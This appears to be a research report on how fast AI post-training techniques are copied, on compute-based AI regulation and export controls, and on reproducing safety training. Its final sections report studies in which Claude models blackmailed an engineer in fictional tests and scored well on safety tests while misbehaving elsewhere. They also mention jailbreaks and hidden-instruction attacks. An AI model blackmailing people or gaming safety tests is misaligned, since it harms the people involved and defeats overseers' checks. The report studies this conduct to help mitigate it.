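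With a constant hazard λ, the probability that a technique is still uncopied after t months is e^(−λt). A technique copied at month t contributes λe^(−λt) to the likelihood of the data, and one still uncopied contributes e^(−λt). Multiplying all six gives

λ⁴ · e^(−λ(1 + 4 + 4 + 7 + 6 + 10)) = λ⁴ · e^(−32λ)

The likelihood is largest when λ = 4/32, or 0.125 a month, which is the number of copies divided by the total months of waiting, including the waits for techniques not yet copied. The mean lag is 1/λ = 8 months, twice the average for the techniques that were copied, and the median is ln(2)/λ, or about 5.5 months. A new technique of the same kind would have a 53% chance of being copied within six months and a 78% chance within a year.

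Four copies are very little evidence. A 90% confidence interval for the mean runs from roughly 4 to 23 months.

A second method checks the median without assuming a constant hazard. One of the six techniques was copied at month 1, leaving 5/6 uncopied. Two of the remaining five were copied at month 4, leaving 5/6 × 3/5 = 1/2. The uncopied share stays at 1/2 until month 7, so the median lies between 4 and 7 months, consistent with the first estimate.

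The longer a technique goes uncopied, the more likely it is to be hard to copy, but a constant hazard doesn't account for this. It gives a technique that has gone uncopied for ten months the same forecast as a new one, about another 5.5 months. Suppose that outsiders can never copy 20% of techniques and take six months on average to copy the rest. If a technique is still uncopied after ten months, the chance that outsiders can never copy it has risen from 20% to 57%.

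The same arithmetic gives a rough comparison between AI and older industries. If rivals imitate 60% of products within four years, the hazard is −ln(0.4)/4, or 0.23 a year, and the median lag is three years. For post-training, large rivals matched, at least in part, instruction following after about 7 months, reasoning after 4.3, web research after 7 and coding agents after 5. These four lags average 5.8 months, which implies a median of about 4 months if the hazard is constant.

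The AI lag figure is probably too low because it leaves out techniques that nobody matched. If two more techniques from the same period had each gone a year without being matched, the mean would double to 11.8 months and the median would be 8.2 months.

### What would change the hazard

Greater secrecy would slow reproduction, though in the past it has done so by months rather than years. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. DeepSeek matched o1 within months despite OpenAI's secrecy about it. Hiding that a technique exists is likely to work better than hiding how it works, because rivals won't know to look for it.

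Unreleased models distort estimates of replication lags, just as they distort estimates of the gap between whole models. DeepMind had matched GPT-3 with Gopher long before it published the result, so to outsiders it seemed to take longer to catch up than it did.

User data could produce longer leads than secrecy does, since learning how online reinforcement learning works doesn't give a rival any users. Lambert considers this the first technical area that closed labs can clearly dominate. A large company with its own popular product would be in a much better position than a university team.

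The lag also depends on how many groups are trying, because the hazard is roughly M × p. If half of ten equally capable groups dropped out, the expected wait for the first copy would double. Lambert, in Interconnects, expects Chinese developers of open models to have trouble getting funding, possibly before the end of 2026, and expects this to affect their models' capabilities three to nine months later.

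### Agents that replicate papers

AI agents could raise the hazard by doing the copier's work. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a benchmark that measures how well they do this. Its 310 tasks come from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and on AI for science. An agent receives a paper with one figure of results blacked out, and has 60 minutes and a seventh of an Nvidia H200 chip to run an experiment and reproduce the figure. If the original experiment was too large, the agent has to design a smaller one that tests the same claim.

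Another AI system grades the attempt from 0 to 1 on five points:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- whether the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether it acted honestly

The grader can inspect the agent's code and run it again.

Falck and colleagues also trained their own agent, Faraday, an open-weight Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. Faraday directs a much larger model, GPT-5.5, which writes the code. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 242 of the tasks, with the grader's scores as the reward. Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of those machine-learning tasks and on 60% of the 68 science tasks it had not trained on. On the science tasks, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

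The 60% figure is more informative because Faraday had practised on the tasks behind the 73%. Neither figure is a success rate, since an agent can beat its rivals on a task and still fail to replicate the result.

Some of the failures would mislead someone trying to reproduce a technique. One paper in the set tests whether a Minecraft agent can reuse skills it has learned. Claude hand-coded the skills, so it produced a figure without testing the claim. Faraday ran the learning phase first and then tested the skills on new tasks.

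The grader's rankings match those of human experts only loosely. Falck and colleagues asked experts who had a PhD or were close to one to rank attempts, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Agreement between the grader and the experts was 0.19 on attempts chosen because two versions of the grader ranked them differently. Agreement between two experts was only 0.30, so good replication is hard for anyone to judge. In a separate test on 41 attempts for which the grader strongly favoured Faraday, the experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29.

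The results most relevant to post-training are that every agent did worse on more recent papers and that papers on language models were among the hardest. Falck and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contains less about recent work and that recent experiments are harder to scale down. More capable models have come out since, so replication scores have probably risen.

Agents of this kind work from a published description, so they can't copy a method that a laboratory has never described. They can fill in details that a paper omits, which is much of what a human copier spends time on. But they don't shorten the final training run. Ho points out that even a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. If a large rival takes six months, including three for that run, and agents halve the remaining time, the lag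 falls to four and a half months. The leading laboratories have the same agents and more chips to run them on, so the frontier would probably move faster too.

### A forecast by type of technique

The forecasts below measure the lag from when outsiders can first use a model trained with the technique to when a copier recovers at least 80% of the gain on tests it did not tune for. A large rival has its own strong base model and millions of dollars to spend, while a small team spends under $10,000 on data and the final training run. Each range has an 80% chance of containing the true lag if companies keep releasing strong open-weight models and selling access to their best closed models. The ranges are judgements based on a few cases, widened to allow for techniques that nobody has copied.

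| Type of technique | Large rival: median (range) | Small team: median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Skills with checkable answers, such as competition maths | 4 months (1 to 12) | 8 months (3 to 24) |
| Long tasks with software tools, such as coding | 6 months (3 to 15) | 14 months (6 to 36) |
| Broad quality as an assistant, where no program can check the answer | 8 months (4 to 20) | 30 months (12 to more than 60) |
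| Skills learned from private user data | 12 months (4 to more than 48) if the rival has many users of its own | Probably still uncopied after 3 years |

The medians for small teams are longer than the lags of the early cheap copies because they use a higher standard for what counts as reproduction. Sky-T1 and s1, for instance, came close to o1-preview only in maths. Tülu 3 took two years to reproduce broad quality, even with a research institute's budget.

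Lambert expects the best open models to stay six to nine months behind the best closed ones, which is close to the lags in the middle rows for large rivals. He thinks they will stay closest in coding, where public code is plentiful and programs can check the results. The forecast for user data is the least certain, because no laboratory has yet shown publicly how large an advantage such data gives.

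If companies stopped releasing strong open-weight models, small teams would lose their base models and teacher models. If that halved their hazard, the medians in the last column would double, to 16 months for checkable skills and 28 for coding. Large rivals have their own base models, so their lags would change much less. If laboratories instead kept new techniques inside unreleased models, the lags in the table would start later for everyone. Rivals would also lose the head start from knowing that a technique works, which Cottier put at about six months for GPT-3.

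## What happens to rules that count training compute?

In the forecasts above, a small team spending under $10,000 would typically copy a skill with checkable answers about eight months after outsiders can first use it. The main laws on advanced AI apply to models trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. At $2 per GPU-hour, with H100 chips running at half their theoretical speed, reaching the lower threshold costs about $11 million and reaching the higher one about $110 million. Lawmakers wrote these laws with the first developers of a capability in mind, and cheap copies can fall far below both thresholds.

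### Why lawmakers chose compute

A useful legal test is one that a developer can apply before training starts. Training compute passes because developers have to reserve chips well in advance and can estimate the total. For a standard language model with P parameters, trained on D tokens, it is about

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. More parameters and more data both tend to make a model more capable, and training compute reflects both. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which give this example, call compute an imperfect proxy for capability but the most suitable one at present.

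Governments can also check compute from outside, at least roughly, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking the chips rather than searching for secret data centres. They would prefer a rule based on evidence that a model is safe, but they think the science is too immature. They therefore use pre-training compute as a stand-in, and warn that agreements might later have to cover post-training.

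### What each law counts

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this higher threshold, and may argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

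All compute that contributes to a model's abilities counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold, including fine-tuning and generating private training data. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for evaluations, reward models and failed experiments doesn't count. The search for a recipe therefore adds little or nothing to the total, even though it often uses much more compute than the final run.

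When the original developer trains a model further, the new compute is added to the old, so Z.ai's extra post-training for GLM-5.3 would count together with all the compute it had already used on the same base. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if its own training uses more than a third of the original compute. If it can't determine or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

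*California SB 53* (2025) sets a higher threshold of 10^26 operations and counts the compute used in any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Developers above this threshold must publish a short transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents. Heavier duties, such as publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risk, apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

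New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions. New York's final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines large developers by revenue, while the earlier version used spending on compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the Illinois thresholds "materially identical" to those of the other two states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

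| Law | Compute line | Who has the heaviest duties | Post-training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Any provider above the line, or one the Commission designates | Counts; an outsider becomes responsible above a third of the original compute | Generating private data counts; training the teacher doesn't |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Counts | Not in the definitions |
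| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as California | Counts | Repealed in 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as California, with audits | Counts | Not in the definitions |

New York came closest to covering copies. In the original bill, the New York State Senate extended the term "frontier model" to any model made by distilling one, and defined distillation as supervised training of a smaller model, using a larger model or its outputs, to reach similar capabilities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) adds that the clause applied only to developers who spent at least $5 million on distillation. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. That version repealed the earlier text, including this clause, so 2025 descriptions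 of the Act are out of date on this point.

The clause would have covered few of the copies described so far. Sky-T1 and SERA, for example, cost a tiny fraction of the $5 million minimum. The teacher also had to be a frontier model in its own right, which R1 was not. The definition included only supervised training, so a developer could have used a rival's model to write tasks and grade answers for reinforcement learning without falling under the clause.

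The state laws are less clear about a company that starts from someone else's open-weight model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks that SB 53 probably counts the base model's compute as well as the company's own. On that reading, Airbnb could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a large enough Qwen model for customer service. If only the company's own compute counts, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, could offer near-frontier models with little oversight. Alibaba doesn't disclose how much compute it used for Qwen, so neither a company that fine-tunes it nor the regulator could calculate the total with confidence.

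### How a capable model ends up below the line

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a fixed capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it falls tenfold in ln(10)/ln(g) years. With g = 3, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP to train today will need 10^24 FLOP about 2.1 years from now.

Estimates of g vary widely. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, or 1.7 times a year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites a range of 3 to 60 times, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate was six. The table applies each rate to the EU's 2023 threshold.

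| Yearly fall in compute | Time to fall tenfold | FLOP needed in 2026 for what took 10^25 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 4.4 years | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 60 times | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The last row can't be right for whole models trained from scratch. It implies that one H100 could reproduce a leading model of 2023 in about a day, which nobody has come close to doing. A rate of 60 may describe some recent periods or skills, but not three years of progress in general ability. At any of the other rates, the EU's threshold no longer covers a new model that only matches the best of 2023.

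A developer who starts from a public base model can fall below the compute thresholds without waiting for better algorithms. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours for R1's post-training. Even at half the chips' theoretical speed, that is only about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2.6% of the EU's threshold and 0.26% of California's. The final run of s1 took about 10^19 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the EU's threshold.

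Suppose an outsider, rather than DeepSeek, had trained R1 from the base model V3. That training took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million DeepSeek used for V3 and far below the one-third threshold in the Commission's guidelines. The outsider would therefore normally not have become the provider of R1, even though R1 was one of the best reasoning models in the world.

Distillation also adds very little to the count. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. Generating the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to train its Qwen copies therefore took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Training the 32-billion-parameter copy on them took another 8 × 10^20, using the formula above. The total is about a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold.

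Models of similar ability, such as R1 and o1, can fall on different sides of a threshold. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and that o1 took 4 × 10^25, above it. Both are below the 10^26 threshold in the state laws. The figure for o1 is speculative, since it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and spent relatively little compute on post-training. If the true figure were a quarter as large, o1 would be right at the EU's threshold.

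The Commission could still have designated a model like R1 if the rules had been in force when it was released. But the Commission designates models one at a time, and someone has to notice each model and argue for designating it.

### Who meets new dangers first

Falling compute requirements help large developers as well as small ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer gets more performance from the compute it already has (the performance effect).

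If algorithms become three times as efficient, a small developer with 10^24 FLOP can train a model that would previously have taken 3 × 10^24, and a large one with 10^26 can train a model that would have taken 3 × 10^26. The small developer gains new capabilities, but the large one still has a hundred times as much effective compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest investors in compute will tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Governments can therefore learn about a danger from a few companies and prepare before it spreads.

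This is a good argument for keeping some compute threshold. A threshold that only a few companies cross can provide early warning even if it does nothing about later copies. Epoch AI gives further reasons to expect the leaders to stay ahead. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, and some inventions, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, save more compute in larger models. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed many of the main advances, including reasoning models.

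However, the warning may be short. With g = 3 and a fixed compute budget, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 2.1 years to reach the leader's current level, but open models have recently trailed by roughly six to eight months. Followers increase their compute budgets and learn from the leader's outputs and published methods, so the compute gap alone overstates how long they take to catch up.

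The argument also relies on everyone looking for the same capabilities. A small developer who specialised in hacking or virology might find a dangerous ability that larger companies had avoided or never tested for. That seems more likely for abilities that depend on unusual training data than for those that emerge from general skill, such as planning a long attack.

### The closing window

Barnett, who works at MIRI, considers an international ban on training runs above a certain size, a much stronger policy than any of the four laws. He thinks governments are gradually losing the ability to impose such a ban, though he doesn't argue that they must impose it now.

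Such a ban works only if dangerous models need large clusters that inspectors can monitor, and if anything trained below the limit is safe. Better algorithms undermine both conditions. The limit has to keep falling, and eventually a dangerous run fits on a cluster too small for anyone to track. Barnett writes that this kind of control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough for such a run. Distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, makes control harder even sooner because each site can stay below the size that triggers inspection.

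Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few. Once a developer releases the weights of a dangerous model, a government would have to control every small cluster that can run it. Secret copies are hard to rule out even before a release, because the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and training produces many copies.

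Barnett rates how easily governments could undo each of these changes. He considers it almost impossible to reverse algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model, and difficult to reverse the spread of untracked chips. Because nobody knows where the point of no return is, he recommends acting early by tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated.

Barnett's conclusion doesn't contradict Pilz, Heim and Brown, because large developers can be the first to encounter a danger even if small ones become impossible to stop some years later. For the years between, Pilz, Heim and Brown put more weight on governments preparing for a capability to spread, while Barnett puts more on keeping the option to prevent it. His case is strongest for dangers that a single user could cause and that society couldn't defend against. As he acknowledges, it applies less to disclosure laws such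 as SB 53, because they aren't meant to stop anyone from training a model.

### Moving the line

Whether a government should raise or lower a training-compute threshold depends on what the threshold is for. Better algorithms let developers reach the same dangerous capabilities with less compute, so a government that wants to keep covering those capabilities has to lower the threshold. If it wants to cover only the most advanced models, it has to raise the threshold as training budgets grow.

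The EU's definition supports raising the compute threshold, because the Commission reads "high-impact capabilities" as those of the most advanced models at a given time, not as a fixed level. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross 10^25 within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note had listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. A higher threshold would spare regulators many models that are no longer near the frontier, but it would leave cheap copies even further below it.

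Lowering the threshold to keep up with gains in training efficiency would cover many harmless models and still leave out someone who post-trains a public base model for a few thousand dollars. If efficiency improved threefold each year, the EU would have needed to cut its threshold to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP by 2026. The Commission's list of examples includes a language model that took exactly that much compute but has only 1.7 billion parameters, small enough for an ordinary laptop. It took that much because its developer trained it on an enormous amount of text for its size.

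### Counting more of the compute

Regulators could instead count the teacher model's training compute as part of the student's. Curl suggests that California may need to do this, because otherwise a company could train a very large model, distil it into a smaller one with similar abilities, and release only the smaller one. SB 53 already limits this loophole, since a company that trained the large model remains a frontier developer and its safety plan has to cover internal use. The loophole is larger when the teacher belongs to someone else, because the company that makes the copy may never train a model using anywhere near 10^26 operations.

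If the rule counted all of the teacher's training compute, s1's total would include all the compute behind Google's Gemini, because s1 learned from 1,000 Gemini answers. Counting a share in proportion to the number of tokens would be fairer but would add almost nothing. Neither method works well, because what a student gains depends more on which answers it learns from than on how much compute went into training the teacher.

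The EU's one-third rule has a different weakness, which is that it counts each group's modification separately. If one group adds 20% to a model's original compute and a second group adds another 20%, neither crosses the threshold, even though the combined 40% is more than a third. The Commission says that few modifications meet the test now and that it expects more to do so as modifiers use more compute.

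### Company size and measured ability

The revenue test in the state laws is easy to apply and spares universities and start-ups from heavy duties. It also fits the expectation that large companies will encounter new dangers first. But revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can build. A start-up with billions in investment and few customers could train a frontier model and face only the lighter duties. Curl would limit the law to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would exempt Airbnb but not Google.

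California's legislature anticipated the problem with copies. SB 53's findings state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's list of agency reports. The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour definitions based on compute and revenue over those based on test scores.

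Measured ability would be the most direct trigger. A law could apply to any model that completes a certain kind of cyberattack, whatever its training cost. This would have treated R1 and o1 more alike. But developers learn a model's abilities only after training it, and a test result can go out of date as soon as someone trains the model further, as Z.ai did to make GLM-5.3. Barnett adds that red lines are hard to set because existing benchmarks often fail to capture the abilities that matter.

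Compute thresholds and ability tests work better together. Regulators can use a high compute threshold to identify in advance the few models to examine first, then use ability tests to decide which other models need attention, including open-weight ones trained with much less compute. The EU has most of the legal powers for this approach, since it can designate models and add benchmarks to its criteria. But a designation is of limited use once anyone can download the weights and anonymous users are modifying them.

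### When reinforcement learning grows

Compute thresholds were least informative about post-training when post-training used little compute. The leading laboratories now use far more compute for reinforcement learning, and all four laws count it, so a model's total training compute should again be a better indicator of how capable it is.

The one-third rule counts operations rather than hours, so an outsider could do ten times as much post-training as R1 received and still be exempt. That much training would take 1.47 million GPU-hours, or 52% of the time spent on V3. But chips do fewer operations per hour while a model writes its answers. If they did a third as many, the share would drop to about 17%, which is below the threshold.

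This makes thresholds a better guide to the companies that pay for the large runs than to the ones that copy the results. A follower can fine-tune on the finished model's answers with a tiny fraction of the compute. Training thresholds also don't count the compute a model uses when it answers. Barnett points out that letting a model reason for longer can raise its abilities after training has ended, so even an accurate count of training compute can understate what a user with a large budget could do.

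### Chips and export controls

Export controls on advanced chips restrict access to hardware directly, regardless of any compute threshold in law. They do little to stop a cheap copy such as s1, because they cannot deny a country the few chips needed to train one. Training V3 took the equivalent of about 4,000 chips running for a month, and newer base models and reinforcement learning runs can take far more. Export controls are more likely to affect work on that scale.

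Chip controls are therefore less effective at keeping an existing skill from a rival. A rival that can download a strong base model and collect answers from a better one needs few chips to copy the skill. But copying also makes chips a more important part of any lead that remains, because when methods spread within months, a rival can match them more easily than it can match a much larger stock of hardware.

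Epoch AI's assessment from April 2026 fits this view. Epoch described compute as the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. It thought the gap between American and Chinese developers was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because of export controls and China's slower chip production. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, had said that the gap might be widening. Epoch also named smuggling chips and renting them through cloud services as the main ways around the controls.

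Barnett proposes that governments encourage cloud rental and restrict direct sales to small buyers, because chips in a few large data centres are easier to monitor. Export controls also help with monitoring, even if they don't keep a rival behind. Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating chips in fewer countries means fewer governments have to take part in an agreement.

The United States has also tried to control access to finished models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled the models for everyone. The shutdown cut off anyone who wanted to train on the models' answers, which chip controls can't do, but businesses and government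 users in allied countries lost access too.

A month later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which gave those users an open-weight alternative, though a weaker one for hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American assessment in which Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models, tested with their safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times. A harder test required models to turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 never took full control in 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. In July 2026, restricting access to the leading models could therefore still have kept the most advanced attack skills from some users, but an attacker who needed only occasional success against a weakly defended network could download a good enough model.

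## Are safety techniques copied as readily as capabilities?

Both the skill and the safety training of a model such as Kimi K3 affect whether it helps an attacker who downloads it. Outsiders have reproduced the best-known published safety methods on small models, in one case within four months and with a few GPU-hours of training. But the developers of leading open models have adopted such methods unevenly, and a team that copies one will find it hard to check that it works.

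### Open versions of published methods

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic described how developers can make a model less harmful by writing a short list of principles instead of collecting human labels for harm. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it. The model is then trained with SFT to give the rewritten answer straight away. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers under similar principles, and its choices replace human preferences in reinforcement learning.

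In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated both stages in April 2025, 28 months later, using Meta's Llama 3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters compared with about 52 billion for Anthropic's model. After training on 10,000 rewritten conversations and 5,000 preference pairs judged by GPT-4o, the model gave in to 42% of the harmful requests in a standard test set, down from 71%. Its chat score on MT-Bench fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10, and it began to repeat polite closing sentences. Zhang traced the repetition to strings of emojis in the rewritten answers and concluded that small models struggle to improve themselves, but one model trained on uncleaned data is weak evidence for that conclusion.

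The 28 months are a poor measure of how hard the method was to copy, because Anthropic had put its principles, prompts and a set of harmful questions online, so outsiders could have tried much sooner. The central idea of using AI judgements in place of human ones spread sooner. Tunstall and colleagues used it for Zephyr in October 2023, though to make answers more helpful rather than less harmful.

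OpenAI described deliberative alignment in December 2024. In this method, a reasoning model receives a request and the written safety policy that covers it, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. The developer then removes the policy and fine-tunes a model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so that the model learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning.

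In April 2025, Wang, Tu and colleagues released an open version of the fine-tuning stage in *STAR-1*. They had no public policies or data to work from, so they wrote policies for eight kinds of harm, drawing on the usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. They gave DeepSeek-R1 each request with the relevant policy, and GPT-4o graded the responses for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three, and the team kept 1,000 of these, balanced across harms and sources.

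Wang and colleagues trained several of the Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on the 1,000 examples took 45 minutes on eight Nvidia A5000 cards, or six GPU-hours. The table's safety columns show the average percentage of safe answers on four tests, and its reasoning columns show the average score on five tests of maths, science, code and general knowledge.

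| Model | Safety: Alibaba's or Meta's own version | Safety: distilled from R1 | Safety: after STAR-1 | Reasoning: distilled from R1 | Reasoning: after STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 81.6 | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.7 | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0 | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |

The lag of under four months is slightly shorter than the 120 days Sky-T1 took to follow o1-preview. The six GPU-hours cover only the last step, as Sky-T1's figure did, and leave out R1's 41,000 answers and GPT-4o's grading. The safety tests consist of requests a model should refuse, so a model that refused everything would score 100. The reasoning scores show that these models don't refuse everything, but they might still refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. Wang and colleagues did not compare their models with OpenAI's, so they reproduced the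 method without showing that it works as well as the original.

Open researchers took longer to copy character training, which shapes an assistant's personality and apparent values. Anthropic described it in June 2024 without giving full details. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first open version 17 months later, in November 2025. One of the paper's four authors works at Anthropic, so it is imperfect evidence of what outsiders can do alone.

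The method starts with about ten sentences in the first person, such as "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". A teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, answers a range of prompts in that character, and DPO trains a smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then writes 12,000 descriptions of itself and conversations with itself, and SFT on this text adds details that the original sentences left out.

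Maiya and colleagues trained each of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to take on 11 characters. To test the training, they let each model choose between pairs of traits and had a judge guess the choice from its answers. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards, so the models had taken on much the same character. Their scores on standard capability tests barely changed, and the new characters were harder to break than characters set by a prompt.

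### Safety training on a small budget

Two studies from 2026 suggest that effective safety datasets can be very small. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) addresses a failure that Anthropic had found in its own models. In fictional tests where a model has a strong goal and discovers an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

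Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model behaved well in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained why the model acted as it did, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens of such data. Kutasov and colleagues got the same result from 3 million tokens of quite different data, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. That is less than a thousandth of the 4 billion tokens DeepSeek used to distil R1 into Qwen.

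A developer copying the technique would need high-quality data. Claude drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write the data because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the failure they wanted to remove. A developer with a less reliable model might therefore copy every step and get a much smaller benefit.

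In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for methods to mitigate ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), privacy violations and following instructions hidden in a document. An earlier agent, released as open source by Zhang, Sleight and Benton in *A3* (2026), had reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

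Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and built on whatever scored best. Each trial had about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. On deception, the best method closed 85%, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. This comparison favors the agents because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

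The search was also cheap. Its 240 agent-hours cost $960 at $4 each, excluding training. An earlier Anthropic project cost $22 per agent-hour including training, and at that rate the same search would cost about $5,300. Anyone who reuses the winning method pays for half an hour on one chip.

Chen and colleagues also barred the agents from training on a stronger model's answers. About three quarters of the methods used text the small model had generated itself. Alpaca, s1 and SERA all needed a stronger model to teach them, so some safety behaviour may be easier to reproduce than a new skill. A plausible reason is that the model already has the knowledge. For example, a model that flatters its users often has the information to answer correctly and only needs training to do so.

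The approach also worked on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours searching for ways to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. The best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a set of simulated conversations, while the released model closed 72%. However, the early version had already had some safety training, and the search optimized for the same kind of test that was used for the final score.

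### Checking that a copy works

A team can check that it has copied a maths skill by counting right answers, but to check a safety method it has to show that something hardly ever happens, including in situations nobody thought to test. The benchmarks Chen and colleagues used have about 200 examples each. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a test with 200 prompts will miss it 98% of the time (0.9999^200). To have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, the team would need about 30,000 prompts, drawn from the right kind of conversation.

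A model can also score well on a safety test without behaving well in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. An outsider who judged a copy by the blackmail test alone would have concluded that it had succeeded.

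The original failure had a similar cause. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, which did not prepare the model for tasks where it could use software tools. Zhang and Wang and colleagues likewise tested their models on chat requests, so their copies could have the same weakness.

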